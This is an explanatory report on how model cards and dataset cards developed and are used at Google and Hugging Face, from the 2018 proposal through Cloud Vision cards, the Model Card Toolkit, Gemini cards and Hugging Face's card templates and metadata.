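# Model cards and dataset cards in practice at Google and Hugging Face

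## What is a model card, and what did Google publish first?

A model card is a short document that developers publish with a trained machine learning model, stating what the model is for, how it performed in tests and where it fails. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues proposed the format in a 2018 preprint, *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, and presented it at a conference in January 2019. Eight of the nine authors worked at Google. Hugging Face, a company that runs a website for sharing models, later used the README file in each model's folder as the model card.

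The proposed model card has nine sections. Model Details covers who built the model and when, its version and its licence. Intended Use includes out-of-scope uses. Factors lists the groups of people, instruments and environments across which performance may vary. The remaining sections are Metrics, Evaluation Data, Training Data, Quantitative Analyses, Ethical Considerations, and Caveats and Recommendations.

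Mitchell and colleagues wanted test results reported separately for subgroups or conditions (disaggregated) as well as overall, because an average can hide a failure that affects only a few people. Systematic errors in commercial systems had been found only after release, when people reported them. One of those people was Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student whose face the software did not detect. Mitchell and colleagues also asked for intersectional results, which combine two or more characteristics. Their example was a 1976 lawsuit against General Motors. The judges saw that the company employed many women and many Black people, but missed that the women it hired as secretaries were white and the Black people it hired for its factories were men.

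*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) similarly proposed that every dataset come with a document on its motivation, composition, collection and recommended uses, as electronic components come with datasheets. Later, shorter versions are called dataset cards or data cards.

### The two Cloud Vision cards

Google published its first model cards in November 2019. They covered face detection and object detection, two features of Cloud Vision, a service that lets outside developers run Google's image models. Tracy Frey, a director at Google Cloud, wrote in *Increasing transparency with Google Cloud Explainable AI* that the cards were meant to help developers decide which model to use for which purpose and how to deploy it responsibly.

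The model described in Google's *Face Detection* card takes a photo or video as input. For each face, it returns a box, up to 34 landmarks such as the eyes and nose, the angle of the head, and confidence scores. It does not identify anyone. The model is a MobileNet, a compact convolutional neural network, fine-tuned with a single shot multibox detector, which proposes and scores all the boxes in one pass over the image.

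Several of the failure conditions have numeric limits that developers can check against their own pictures. The model may miss a distant face whose pupils are less than 10 pixels apart, or a face that fills more than 90% of the image's height or width. It may also miss a head turned more than 90° to the side, or tilted or rolled more than 45°. Poor light, blur, obstruction and fast movement between video frames can also cause it to fail.

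The test results are based on recall, the share of the faces present that the model finds, and precision, the share of its boxes that contain a face. Suppose a set of photos contains 100 faces, and the model draws 95 boxes, 90 of them correct. Recall is 90/100, or 0.90, and precision is 90/95, or about 0.95. Each box has a confidence score. If a developer lowers the threshold for accepting boxes, the model finds more faces but also produces more false alarms, so recall rises and precision usually falls. Plotting precision against recall at every threshold gives a curve, and the area under it, called PR-AUC, summarizes this trade-off in one number, with 1.0 as a perfect score.

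Google reports that the same model has a PR-AUC of 0.84 on a subset of Open Images, 0.92 on the Face Detection Dataset and Benchmark, and 0.94 on Labeled Faces in the Wild. The ten-point spread comes from the choice of photographs alone. A card with only the last figure would have been accurate, but it would have made the model look better than all three results do together.

For subgroups the card switches to recall. A false alarm is a box with no face in it, so it has no age or skin tone to count it under, whereas a missed face does. Recall is also one minus the false negative rate, and Mitchell and colleagues note that equal false negative rates across groups satisfy a fairness criterion known as Equality of Opportunity. The breakdown by face size shows how disaggregation works in practice:

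| Face size | Share of image area | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme close-up | over 50% | 0.91 |
| Close-up | 25–50% | 0.93 |
| Selfie | 10–25% | 0.94 |
| Waist-up | 5–10% | 0.93 |
| Small group | 1–5% | 0.93 |
| Crowd | under 1% | 0.93 |

The model misses nine in 100 extreme close-ups but only six in 100 selfies, a difference that an overall recall of about 0.93 would hide. Beside these figures, Google writes that recall "varies significantly" with face size and is better for crowds and groups than for close-ups. The table only partly supports this, since recall is the same for crowds and ordinary close-ups, though the gaps may be wider at other thresholds.

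Google calls the gaps in recall by perceived skin tone, gender presentation and age "relatively small". They are all under 3%, yet Google describes an only slightly wider spread for face size, three points, as significant. Both descriptions are defensible, but the figures are a better guide than the wording. The figures also have margins of error. The card shows results only for categories with more than 400 faces in the test set, and a category near that minimum with a recall of 0.93 would have a 95% margin of error of roughly 2.5 points either way, about as wide as the gaps themselves. Larger categories have narrower margins, and Google offered the raw results for download.

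Paid annotators assigned the demographic labels by looking at the pictures, and the card describes these labels as perceived. That follows the 2018 advice to use labels that people chose for themselves or else to mark them clearly as perceived.

The model in Google's *Object Detection* card draws labelled boxes around objects such as clothes, animals and vehicles. It combines a single shot detector with a ResNet-101 (a 101-layer image network) and a feature pyramid, which supplies image features at several scales so the model can find both large and small objects. An object must cover at least 1% of the image, and the model may miss it if less than a quarter of it is visible. Google recommends images of at least 300,000 pixels.

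The main metric is mean average precision (mAP), which summarises each class's precision over the range of recall and then takes the mean over all classes. The model scored 0.43 on the public Open Images validation set and 0.34 on an internal set of about 5,000 pictures of consumer products. With the threshold set so that 60% of its boxes were correct, it found 42% of the objects in the public set and 36% in the internal one. The lower figures are the better guide for a retailer planning to run the model on product photos. The model can recognise all 210 classes in the internal set, so unfamiliar classes do not explain the drop. Outsiders cannot repeat the internal test, although Mitchell and colleagues had asked for evaluation data that third parties can use.

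Results by class vary far more than the face detector's results by group. Google reports scores above 70% on both metrics for cars and animals, and below 30% for toys, food and certain appliances, though the card's chart shows the animal category as a whole at 0.5 to 0.6. Performance also falls as the labels get more specific. For example, telling several foods apart is harder than recognising food.

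The card also gives two different counts of the Open Images classes the model can recognise. The count is 518 out of 600 in the overview and 547 in the dataset description further down. A third figure, "550+", describes the model's full range and could include classes outside Open Images, but the first two cannot both be right. The difference matters because mAP is an average over classes, so a reader who wants to reproduce the 0.43 has to know which classes went into it.

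Set against the nine proposed sections, the two cards look like this:

| Section proposed in 2018 | Face detection | Object detection |
|---|---|---|
| Model Details | Architecture, inputs, outputs | Architecture, inputs, outputs |
| Intended Use | Finding faces; not for estimating crowd size | Finding discrete objects; not background or clutter |
| Factors | Face size, angle, light, blur, obstruction, perceived demographics | Object size and type, light, blur, clutter, camera |
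| Metrics | PR-AUC, recall | mAP, recall at 60% precision |
| Evaluation Data | Three research benchmarks | One public set, one internal |
| Training Data | Only that it differs from the test data | Only that it differs from the test data |
| Quantitative Analyses | By one factor at a time in the written findings | By object class |
| Ethical Considerations | No discussion beyond the lack of identification | No discussion |
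| Caveats and Recommendations | Limits, and advice on speed | Limits, and minimum resolution |

Training data is the largest gap. Mitchell and colleagues asked companies that couldn't describe their training data in full to give at least the basic distribution of groups within it, but neither card does. The missing ethical discussion matters more for face detection than for object detection. The 2018 paper includes the example of surveillance, where the people watching want few missed faces and the people being watched want few false alarms. The face detection card doesn't discuss that use.

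Google's Cloud Vision cards have two smaller omissions compared with the sample cards in the 2018 paper. One sample card, for a smile detector, broke down results by age and gender together and showed that the model wrongly labelled older men as smiling far more often than it did other groups. Google's written findings for face detection treat each demographic variable separately, which could miss this kind of problem. The other sample card compared versions 1 and 5 of a toxic-comment classifier, because the early version had performed badly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian". Neither Cloud Vision card gives a version number or development date in its text, so a developer cannot tell whether the results still apply to the service's current model.

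In other respects, Google offered more than a two-page document could. Readers could choose a dataset and a variable, see the results change, and try the model on their own picture.

### The Model Card Toolkit

Cards like these take a lot of work. Fang and Miao (2020) gave that as the reason for automating part of the process in *Introducing the Model Card Toolkit for Easier Model Transparency Reporting*. Google released the toolkit as open-source software in July 2020. Its tutorial builds a card for a simple classifier trained on the UCI Census Income dataset, a standard teaching example, to predict from census records whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year.

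The toolkit starts from a schema that fixes which fields a card has, written in JSON, a plain-text format for named fields. The census model's card therefore starts as an empty form that software can fill in and check.

Next, the toolkit fills in whatever the training process has already recorded. Pipelines built with TensorFlow Extended (TFX), Google's software for running machine learning pipelines, log their datasets, training runs and evaluations in a store called ML Metadata. According to TensorFlow's *Model Card* guide, the toolkit takes the model's name and version from the record of the training run. It uses the dataset statistics to chart how many examples fall into each slice of the data, and the evaluation records to chart the model's performance on each slice. These charts become the census card's figures on dataset demographics and model performance. The object detection card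 gave different class counts in different places, which copying the count from such a record would prevent.

The developer then edits the card through a data API, a set of programming commands for reading and changing the card's fields. They choose which metrics and graphs to show, and can leave out results for the slice of data on which the model performs worst. Finally, a template turns the fields into a web page. Google supplied an HTML template, and developers can write their own, for example in Markdown or LaTeX.

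The toolkit makes the easiest sections of a model card easier to fill in, but developers still have to write the hardest ones themselves, because no pipeline logs that information. Fang and Miao list these as intended uses, limitations, trade-offs and ethical considerations, and suggest that developers acknowledge any slice of the data where the model does badly and propose a remedy. The census model's evaluation records can show lower accuracy for some group of people, for example, but a person has to judge whether a lender may reasonably use the model to screen applicants, and write that down.

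The toolkit also gave much less help outside TFX. TensorFlow's *Using Model Card Toolkit for TF Model Transparency* (2020) demonstrates how to make a card manually for an image model fine-tuned to tell cats from dogs. The schema and the data API still work, but the developer supplies the content because there is no metadata store to draw on.

Google no longer maintains the toolkit. In *Model Card Toolkit is now part of TFX Addons*, a contributor posting as codesue announced that Google was handing it to a community group that would depend on volunteers for fixes and documentation. The owner then archived the code repository on 27 September 2024, making it read-only. RepositoryStats' *tensorflow / model-card-toolkit* page lists 427 stars and 87 copies made by other users, modest numbers for a tool that Google meant for all machine learning practitioners. The component that generated cards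 automatically inside a TFX pipeline moved to the volunteers' library.

### Google's cards since the fixed fields

Google's *Model Cards* page still describes the toolkit as valuable, but explains that the company no longer follows a fixed set of fields because users need different information about different models. For example, users of a translation model need guidance on slang and dialect, while users of a dog breed classifier need to know about odd camera angles. The page also notes that generative models brought risks and safety measures that the 2018 fields did not cover, and that new industry benchmarks keep appearing. Google now describes cards as technical artifacts for developers, with some use to companies, regulators and end users.

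The case for flexible content is fair, and Mitchell and colleagues had allowed for tailoring. But they also wanted people to compare candidate models side by side, which is hard when the fields differ. The change of audience departs more clearly from their proposal, because their list of readers included people affected by a model's decisions, who might use the card to seek a remedy.

Google DeepMind's *Model cards* index listed more than fifty cards in November 2026, from Gemini 1.0 to Gemini 4 Argon. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) is a typical recent card. It has headings for model information, model data, hardware and software, distribution, evaluation, intended usage and limitations, content safety, and frontier safety. The frontier safety section covers tests for capabilities that could cause severe harm. Most of the 2018 topics still appear in some form.

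However, the fields for architecture, training data, data processing, hardware, acceptable usage and safety policies only refer the reader to the Gemini 3.7 Flash card. That card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026), names Gemini 3.6 Flash as the model it builds on. Earlier in the year, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* referred readers to the Gemini 3 Flash card for architecture and data, and its *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* referred them to the Gemini 3 Pro card. This avoids repetition when new versions come out every few weeks, but the card is no longer a short document that a user can read by itself.

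Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) shows a model card's fields filled in. Its eight pages describe a mixture-of-experts model, which activates only part of its network for each piece of input. The card lists the training data by type: public datasets, crawled web pages, licensed material, data from users of Google products, and synthetic data. This is more than the Cloud Vision cards offered, though it includes no amounts and names no dataset. The frontier safety table gives specific results. For example, the model solved 11 of 12 hard cybersecurity challenges in an older test set, but solved none of the 13 in a newer set from start to finish.

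The content safety results are harder to use. Google DeepMind reports them for Gemini 3.8 Flash only as changes from Gemini 3.7 Flash. On the multilingual test, where lower is better, the score rose by 5.4 percentage points, which Google calls a slight regression. Without the starting level, a reader cannot tell whether violations went from 1% to about 6% or from 30% to about 35%. Readers also cannot add up the changes from card to card, because Google revises the tests and warns that results are not directly comparable with earlier ones. Google says staff reviewed the losses by hand and found them overwhelmingly false positives or not egregious. It gives one figure for all the languages in the test, so a speaker of any one of them learns little. The 2019 face detection card was more informative in this respect because it gave absolute recall for each face size.

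For the most capable models, the detail now appears in reports separate from the model card. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has chapters on safeguards, monitoring after launch, misuse risks and outside testing.

Splitting the material between a brief card and a fuller report led to a public dispute in 2025. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro as a preview in late March without a card. Fortune reported in *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025) that critics saw this as a breach of commitments Google had made to the US government in 2023 and at an international summit in 2024. Google published a six-page card about three weeks after the release. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank, called it "meager" (Kahn and Nolan, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, 2025). He said it lacked results from red-teaming,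 in which testers try to provoke dangerous outputs, and thought Google either had not finished its safety tests or was withholding the results until general release. Meta's card for Llama 4 was about as long and drew similar criticism.

Google told Kahn and Nolan that any suggestion it had broken its commitments was "inaccurate". Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) states the company's policy of publishing one detailed technical report per model family, after the family becomes generally available. Whether Google broke its commitments therefore depends largely on whether a preview counts as a release. The critics have the stronger argument that it does, because the public could already use the model. Mitchell and colleagues had proposed that released models be accompanied by cards, and this one had no card for three weeks.

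The longer report appeared in late June, according to Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025). In an open letter in August, the lawmakers accused the company of a "failure to honour" its international commitments and asked for a specific timeline for future safety reports. A Google DeepMind spokesperson told TIME that the company was fulfilling those commitments, and that the UK's AI Security Institute and other outside testers had checked Gemini 2.5. The lawmakers had asked when the public would see the results, but the spokesperson's reply was about whether testing took place.

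## How did Hugging Face build cards into its platform?

Google writes the cards for its own models, but Hugging Face mostly hosts models that other people made, so it needed a format that thousands of outside authors would use without supervision. It chose the README, a file that programmers already write. Each model or dataset on its website, the Hub, has its own folder, called a repository. If the repository contains a file named README.md, the Hub displays it as the card on the model's or dataset's page.

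The file has two parts, according to Hugging Face's *Model Cards* guide. The first is metadata for the Hub's software, a block of structured fields written in YAML (a plain-text format for names and values). The second is ordinary text for people, where authors should describe the model's intended uses, limitations, training, and test results. This format is easy to adopt, but it doesn't require a minimum amount of information, and the Hub displays even a one-line README as a card.

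### How the card ended up beside the model

Hugging Face began letting users upload models around the end of 2019, with version 2.3.0 of Transformers, its open-source library of language models. Hugging Face's *Releases* page for that version also has a heading for new model cards. At first the card was a separate structured file, modelcard.json, and the code for it cites Mitchell and colleagues for its recommended fields. Google took a similar approach a few months later with the fixed schema of its Model Card Toolkit. Hugging Face dropped the structured format, and its *Commit History* for one model shows staff deleting the "deprecated" JSON file before adding a text card.

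Hugging Face first kept the text cards on GitHub, in the repository that holds the Transformers code. It announced this in the notes for version 2.5.0, released in February 2020. Hugging Face's *Commit Graph* shows that by 22 February a contributor was adding an image to the card for a German version of the language model BERT.

According to Hugging Face's *Model sharing and uploading* guide, model authors uploaded a model to the Hub, then proposed its card as a change to the Transformers code, in a subfolder named after the model. They could also send the card with the model files. In *Transformers* (2019, revised 2020), Wolf, Debut and colleagues counted 2,097 user models on the Hub. Each had an automatic landing page, and a card could add training details, datasets and known biases to it.

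On 11 December 2020 Hugging Face moved the cards out of GitHub and into the models' own repositories. Hugging Face's *Model cards now live inside each huggingface.co model repo* gives the reasons as "consistency, ease of use and scalability". Authors could now edit a card on the website, and its history was stored with that of the model files. The library's maintainers no longer had to accept each card, which made the system faster but meant that nobody besides the author had to look at it.

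Someone other than a model's developer can write its card. OpenAI had published its own card for GPT-2, an early language model. Hugging Face staff wrote the Hub's version to complete OpenAI's information and add specific examples of bias (Hugging Face, *Migrate model card from transformers-repo*).

### What the Hub does with the metadata

Suppose a small lab takes CamemBERT, a French language model, and fine-tunes it on ferry passengers' reviews so that it sorts them into positive and negative. The lab and its dataset are invented, but the fields are real:

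```yaml
---
language: fr
license: mit
datasets:
- harbour-lab/ferry-reviews
base_model: camembert-base
pipeline_tag: text-classification
---
```

Each of the last four fields changes both the model's own page and the places where other users can find it:

| Field | On the model's page | In search |
|---|---|---|
| license | Displays the MIT licence | Users can filter models by licence |
| datasets | Links to the ferry reviews, if they are on the Hub | Users can find other models trained on the same data |
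| base_model | Names CamemBERT as the original model | Users can list all models derived from CamemBERT |
| pipeline_tag | Displays the task and sets the type of demo | Users can filter models by task |

In 2020, Hugging Face asked people who fine-tuned models to link to the original model's card so that others could trace how the new model was built. The Hub now creates this link from the base_model field in the card's metadata. A reader of the ferry model's card can follow the link to the CamemBERT card and learn that CamemBERT was trained on the OSCAR dataset. *Building a model card*, a chapter of Hugging Face's online course, uses the CamemBERT card's metadata as an example.

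These links join models into family trees. The Hub infers whether a derivative model is a fine-tuned version, an adapter (a small set of added weights), a quantized version (compressed by storing the weights less precisely) or a merge of several models. Authors can correct the result. In May 2026 the company added a switch that hides all derivatives and a filter that lists only one kind of derivative, as Hugging Face's *Filter Models page by Base Models only* (2026) describes. Both depend on authors filling in the field, so if the lab left it blank, the ferry model would presumably be listed as an original.

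The demo, called a widget, lets visitors try a model on the page. For the ferry model, it would be a box where they type a review. The task field determines the type of widget, but Hugging Face displays one only if an outside company in its Inference Providers programme runs the model. Those companies choose which models to run, so an obscure ferry-review classifier would probably get no demo.

Even so, the lab has a practical reason to complete the metadata, which Hugging Face calls "key for search and categorization". A model with no licence in its metadata doesn't appear when someone filters by licence, and the lab can add one by choosing from a menu. Writing the prose sections has no such benefit. To write a useful paragraph on limitations, the lab might have to test whether its model misreads sarcasm or regional French. That would take far longer than choosing a licence, no search filter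 would use the results, and they might put users off.

Authors can also use metadata to warn visitors. If an author adds the tag "not-for-all-audiences", visitors have to click through a message before they can read the card. But most limitations do not fit into a tag. A reader can learn from the datasets field that the lab used ferry reviews, but not whether tourists or daily commuters wrote them.

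Dataset cards work the same way as model cards. Hugging Face lets authors list a dataset's languages, licence and suitable tasks at the top of its README, and users can then search by those fields.

### Recording test results

Test scores also went into the metadata, in a block called model-index. One entry, for the language model Yi-34B, gives the task (text generation), the dataset (ARC, a set of science questions), the score (64.59) and the source (a public leaderboard). Hugging Face based the format on one from Papers with Code, a website that tracked benchmark results, so that scores could also be included in that site's leaderboards.

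By 2026 Hugging Face had concluded that reported scores were unreliable. According to its *Community Evals* (2026), model cards, papers and evaluation platforms gave different results, and users had no single place to check. In February 2026 the company introduced a format that moves scores out of the README and into separate files in the model's repository.

Hugging Face's *Evaluation Results* guide requires only three values per entry: the benchmark's name on the Hub, the task within it and the score. For example, an author might enter 0.412 for the "diamond" task of GPQA, a set of hard science questions. The Hub then displays the score on the model's page and on the benchmark's leaderboard. Authors can add the date, a link to the source and notes on the set-up, such as whether the model could use tools. InfoQ's *Hugging Face Introduces Community Evals for Transparent Model Benchmarking*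 (2026) reports that the benchmark's owner publishes a file specifying how to run the test, in a format based on the evaluation software Inspect AI. This should make scores from different people easier to compare.

The bigger change is that any user can propose a score for any model. The Hub displays the score with a "community" label without waiting for the model's author to accept it. A "verified" label means that the test ran on Hugging Face's computing service. Developers therefore no longer control everything on their model's page, although they can still close a proposal and hide the result.

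Hugging Face acknowledges that the system will not stop developers from training on test questions. The system also offers little support for the disaggregated evaluation that Mitchell and colleagues wanted. Each entry holds one number for one task, so authors can enter a subgroup's score only if the benchmark's owner has defined that subgroup as a separate task. Otherwise they have to report it in the text.

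### The dataset card template of 2021

Hugging Face needed a template (a list of headings and prompts) for the text part of dataset cards. McMillan-Major, Osei and colleagues (2021) made one for language datasets and describe how in *Reusable Templates and Guides For Documenting Datasets and Models*.

McMillan-Major and colleagues began by listing who would depend on the cards. Organisations such as Hugging Face set the documentation standards, dataset creators write the cards, and users read them to decide whether a dataset suits their needs. The fourth group is people affected by the data or the resulting models, including those whose words are in the dataset. These people may not know technical terms, so the researchers wanted the information to be clear and easy to find. They also noticed that the person adding a dataset to the Hub was often not the person who had made it, and might not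 know the answers needed for the card.

The first version had eight sections:

1. The tasks the dataset supports
2. Its original purpose
3. Its languages
4. The people who made it
5. How they selected and processed the data
6. Its structure, including size, fields, examples and suggested metrics
7. Its known limitations, with social biases listed separately
8. Its licence

Users often combine several datasets for one task, so the dataset card's sections on people and processing had to show how the datasets differed in subject matter or text clean-up. The limitations section covered both bias and misleading shortcuts in the data, because a model that scores well without really doing the task can cause as much harm as a biased one.

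McMillan-Major and colleagues then drafted a card for SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs for testing whether one sentence follows from another, and sent it to SNLI's curators and the Hugging Face team. After reading the comments, they rearranged the template into five sections.

The new first section, Dataset Description, gathered links, a contact person, a summary, tasks, metrics and languages. Dataset Structure came next, so readers no longer had to go through the dataset's history to find the fields or an example.

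The largest change merged the sections on people and processing into one, called Dataset Creation. It opened with the reasons for making the dataset, because readers need them to understand the later choices. A new part on personal information was meant to protect the people in the data and help users comply with privacy law. "Dataset creators" became "dataset curators", to distinguish the people who chose the data from those who wrote the original text, and details about the curators moved to the end of the card. The limitations section grew into Considerations for Using the Data, which also covered possible social effects, good and bad.

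The finished card for ELI5, a dataset of long answers to questions, shows the intended level of detail. The text came from three Reddit forums, and the card lists its language as English "as spoken by users of the target subreddits". Someone building a tool for schoolchildren or hospital patients could tell from that phrase that the style might not fit.

### "More Information Needed"

McMillan-Major and colleagues designed the cards so that anyone in the community could correct or extend them, because a published paper isn't updated when its dataset changes. They expected these updates to matter most in the section on using the data, since people discover new problems as they use a dataset in new ways.

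The placeholder came from the same idea. Hugging Face published the template with "More Information Needed" already under its headings, to encourage authors and other users to add the information when they had it. In a card for the ferry reviews, a heading about annotators with the placeholder below it would at least show readers that an explanation of who labelled the reviews was missing.

An older Hugging Face guide also told authors to enter the placeholder text themselves in any field they could not complete. A reader who sees it therefore cannot tell whether the author looked for the answer and failed or never touched the section.

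McMillan-Major and colleagues named several risks of their own approach. If nobody updates a card after the dataset changes, people may make harmful decisions based on wrong information. Documentation standards can make publishing harder for inexperienced or poorly funded researchers. Authors may also describe a known harm in the card to justify the work, without trying to fix it. Treating cards as living documents helps keep the information correct if someone keeps editing them, but it doesn't stop authors from using a card to excuse a harm.

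Hugging Face later added a dataset card template to huggingface_hub, the library people use to work with the Hub from their own code. An earlier version of the template, *Dataset Card for Dataset Name*, stayed close to the 2021 headings. The newer version starts with who curated, funded and shared the dataset, followed by its languages and licence. The 2021 team had put the curators and the licence at the end and had no field for funding. Listing the sharer separately from the curator addresses the difficulty the team had noticed with uploaders who did not make the data.

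The newer template also has a section on uses, including out-of-scope ones, and combines bias, risks and limitations under one heading. It drops the separate heading for social impact. These changes make the template more direct for someone deciding whether to use a dataset, but it no longer prompts authors to consider the dataset's benefits and harms to society separately.

### Cards that software writes

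Many authors start with a draft card that their training software generates, rather than a blank template. In June 2021 Hugging Face adapted Trainer, the training tool in its Transformers library, to publish models on the Hub with their training metrics and an automatically generated card.

If the ferry lab used Trainer, the card would name CamemBERT and the dataset and give the model's loss (a measure of its error) on the evaluation data. It would also list the training settings, the results at each stage and the software versions, which help another programmer repeat the work. Trainer writes only that more information is needed under the headings for the model's description, intended uses and limitations, and data. The card also contains a request, hidden in a comment, for the author to proofread and complete it. The Model Card Toolkit also left this work to people.

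Other libraries also generate cards. skops' *Model Cards for scikit-learn* describes a tool that writes cards for models built with scikit-learn, a popular library for simpler kinds of machine learning. Hugging Face says that models from Stanza, a language-analysis library with versions for more than 70 languages, come with automatically generated cards.

Hugging Face's course tells students that model cards "are not a requirement when publishing models" and that they need not include every section, though it recommends filling in as many as possible. McMillan-Major and colleagues had suggested that organisations could spread good documentation by requiring it with every submission, and they did this for GEM, a benchmark for text generation. On a site open to anyone, a requirement would have kept out some of the newcomers they worried about, and it might have produced more text without making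 it more informative.

Authors sometimes leave the draft card unfinished, as in two cards uploaded in 2026 that appear in a collection hosted by Hugging Face. One, for a retrained BERT model, still has "YOUR_HUGGING_FACE_USERNAME" in the metadata where the owner's name belongs. The other, for an adapter, is titled "Model Card for Model ID" and has placeholders for its developer and funder. The Hub has also tagged the adapter with a research paper on the carbon emissions of machine learning, because the blank template links to that paper and the Hub turns such links into search tags.

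## What did the 2022 guidebook change in the model card template?

By late 2022 the Hub held 101,041 models, and their authors could organise the cards however they liked. Ezi Ozoani, Marissa Gerchick and Margaret Mitchell, three researchers at Hugging Face, set out to give them a common structure. Mitchell had also led the 2018 proposal. Hugging Face's *Model Card Guidebook* brings together what they released:

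- a new model card template
- an annotated copy that explains how to fill in each part
- a web form for people who want to write a card without programming
- a user study
- a landscape analysis, which surveys other documentation tools

The guidebook gives only the year of the launch. *Model Card Analysis on the Hugging Face Hub* (Schölzel, 2024) dates it to 20 December 2022 but later gives 12 December, apparently by mistake.

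The template probably reaches more authors than the rest of the guidebook because it is the default. According to Hugging Face's *Repository Cards* reference, the huggingface_hub library uses it whenever someone creates a card from a template without specifying a different one.

### Where the headings came from

Ozoani, Gerchick and Mitchell first noted which sections recurred in existing model cards. Hugging Face's *User Studies* says they used roughly the 100 most downloaded models that had cards, while its *THE LANDSCAPE OF ML DOCUMENTATION TOOLS* gives the number as 200. They combined this list of sections with the structure of the card for BLOOM, a large open language model. Card writers often used different headings for similar content, so the team grouped sections by theme and gave each group its most common heading.

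A template based on the headings in popular cards looks familiar to authors, but it can inherit those cards' gaps. The team collected sections on bias and limitations from across the Hub and found that sections on risks were mostly missing. Counting headings alone would therefore have produced a template with no mention of risk. The analysis also concentrated on language models, so image and audio models had less influence on the headings.

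The team used the templates to generate cards for the 200 most downloaded models. It also proposed cards for several dozen models as edits on the Hub, where others could comment on them. Gerchick, posting as Marissa in *Building out the model card*, asked the makers of one widely used model whether she and Ozoani could add optional sections to its card.

The landscape analysis lists 16 tools, chosen mainly because they came with a reusable template. Seven are for documenting datasets, four for models or methods, and five for whole systems. Meta's system card for Instagram, for example, covers the whole feed ranking system, because several models and other software together decide what a user sees. Hugging Face's *Appendix* to the guidebook adds a list of published cards. OpenAI had model cards for its language models GPT-2 and GPT-3 and for CLIP, which matches images with text, and a system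 card for its image generator DALL-E 2. Meta's language model OPT-175B and its chatbot BlenderBot 2.0 also had cards, as did models from Salesforce, NVIDIA, Cohere and the Allen Institute for AI. The appendix also names seven tools for generating cards, including one from Salesforce, one from two US government agencies and Google's Model Card Toolkit. Many organisations had adopted model cards by 2022, but they had not settled on one format.

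### What eight people said about cards

The guidebook describes its user study as one of card usage "at Hugging Face". The study had eight respondents: two machine learning engineers, a lawyer, a developer advocate, an executive assistant, a monetization lead, a policy manager who also did AI research, and a research intern. None took part as someone affected by a model's decisions, although the guidebook lists such people among a card's readers.

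Respondents commented on three card formats. They found the existing card for DistilGPT2, a small language model, concise and readable, but disagreed about its collapsible sections. Most found an interactive card by Nazneen Rajani overwhelming, and several suggested offering it to advanced readers on top of a basic card. That reaction is a little awkward for the idea behind the interactive card, because *Interactive Model Cards* (Crisan, Drouhard and colleagues, 2022), which Rajani co-wrote, had argued for serving readers with a range of expertise, including analysts with no training in machine learning. Respondents generally found Ozoani's own semi-interactive card less overwhelming than Rajani's, but several still thought it was too much or disliked its layout.

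The respondents also ranked Bias, Risks and Limitations second both in the order they read a card's sections and in the order they would write them. It was also the hardest section to write. The difficulty is believable, since one respondent, asked what they disliked about cards, answered "writing them lol bless you". The reading order is weaker evidence because respondents mostly ranked sections in the order the survey listed them, which may have affected the result. In answer to an open-ended question about what they needed to know about a model, the most common response was its task or domain, which three people mentioned.

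Participants also disagreed about how long cards should be. One wanted them to be exhaustive, another valued conciseness, and a third thought most cards were either too short or too long. One complained that every author used a different format, which the team took as support for a standard template. With eight participants, the study could identify problems like these but not show how common they were.

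The team put ready-made text into the web form to help with the hardest section. It collected existing bias and limitations sections from the Hub, grouped them by type of model, and based the text on the wording most common among heavily downloaded models. Authors see suggested text for the model type they select, or a general version if they select none. The team hoped this would help newcomers produce a card and lead experienced authors to write more.

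Suggested text can remind authors about problems common in a type of model, but it isn't evidence about their own model. The invented ferry lab from the previous section could publish a warning about stereotypes without having tested its review classifier for them, and a reader couldn't tell whether it had.

Hugging Face says the prompted text increased the number of cards but gives no figures. Schölzel studied repositories with at least three likes and found that slightly under 90% had a card from December 2020 to September 2023, with no visible jump after the launch. This sample could have missed an increase among beginners, whom the text was meant to help, because their models often get no likes. Cards did become longer from about mid-2023, but Schölzel leaves open whether the guidebook was the cause.

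The web form was still running in September 2025, but most of the files listed in Hugging Face's *Model_Cards_Writing_Tool* had not changed since around the launch, so people who used the form did not automatically get later changes to the template.

### From nine sections to fourteen

Hugging Face's *Annotated Model Card Template*, as it stood in September 2026, has fourteen main sections after the title and table of contents. Six of them are optional. The nine sections that Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2018 fit into five of the fourteen:

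| 2018 section | Current template | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Model Details | Model Details | Kept, with new fields for the funder, the sharer and the base model |
| Intended Use | Uses | Renamed and divided into direct, downstream and out-of-scope use |
| Ethical Considerations; Caveats and Recommendations | Bias, Risks, and Limitations | Merged, with recommendations as a subsection |
| Training Data | Training Details | Expanded to cover the training procedure |
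| Factors; Metrics; Evaluation Data; Quantitative Analyses | Evaluation | Merged |
| No separate section | Environmental Impact; Technical Specifications; Model Examination; Glossary; More Information; Citation; Model Card Authors; Model Card Contact; How to Get Started with the Model | Added, or moved out of Model Details |

The guidebook moved the warnings closer to the top of the card. In the 2018 template, ethical considerations and caveats came last, after all the test results. Bias, Risks, and Limitations is now the third section, directly after the list of out-of-scope uses. Some respondents in the user study had wanted those two topics together.

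The 2018 proposal already included out-of-scope use, but downstream use is new and suits a site where people build on each other's models. Direct use means running the model as it is, and downstream use means fine-tuning it or putting it into a larger product. For CamemBERT, the French language model from the previous section, filling in a missing word would be a direct use, and the ferry lab's review classifier would be a downstream use.

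The Environmental Impact section has fields for the hardware type, hours of use, cloud provider, region and carbon emissions. The region matters because some electricity grids emit much more carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour than others. For example, a 300-watt chip running for 100 hours uses 30 kilowatt-hours, which produces 1.5 kg of carbon dioxide on a grid that emits 0.05 kg per kilowatt-hour and 21 kg on one that emits 0.7 kg. The template links to a calculator for this estimate.

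The getting-started section contains code that readers can copy to run the model. Two respondents had said they needed this. Listing the card's authors gives them credit and makes them accountable for the text, and the contact section shows readers where to send corrections.

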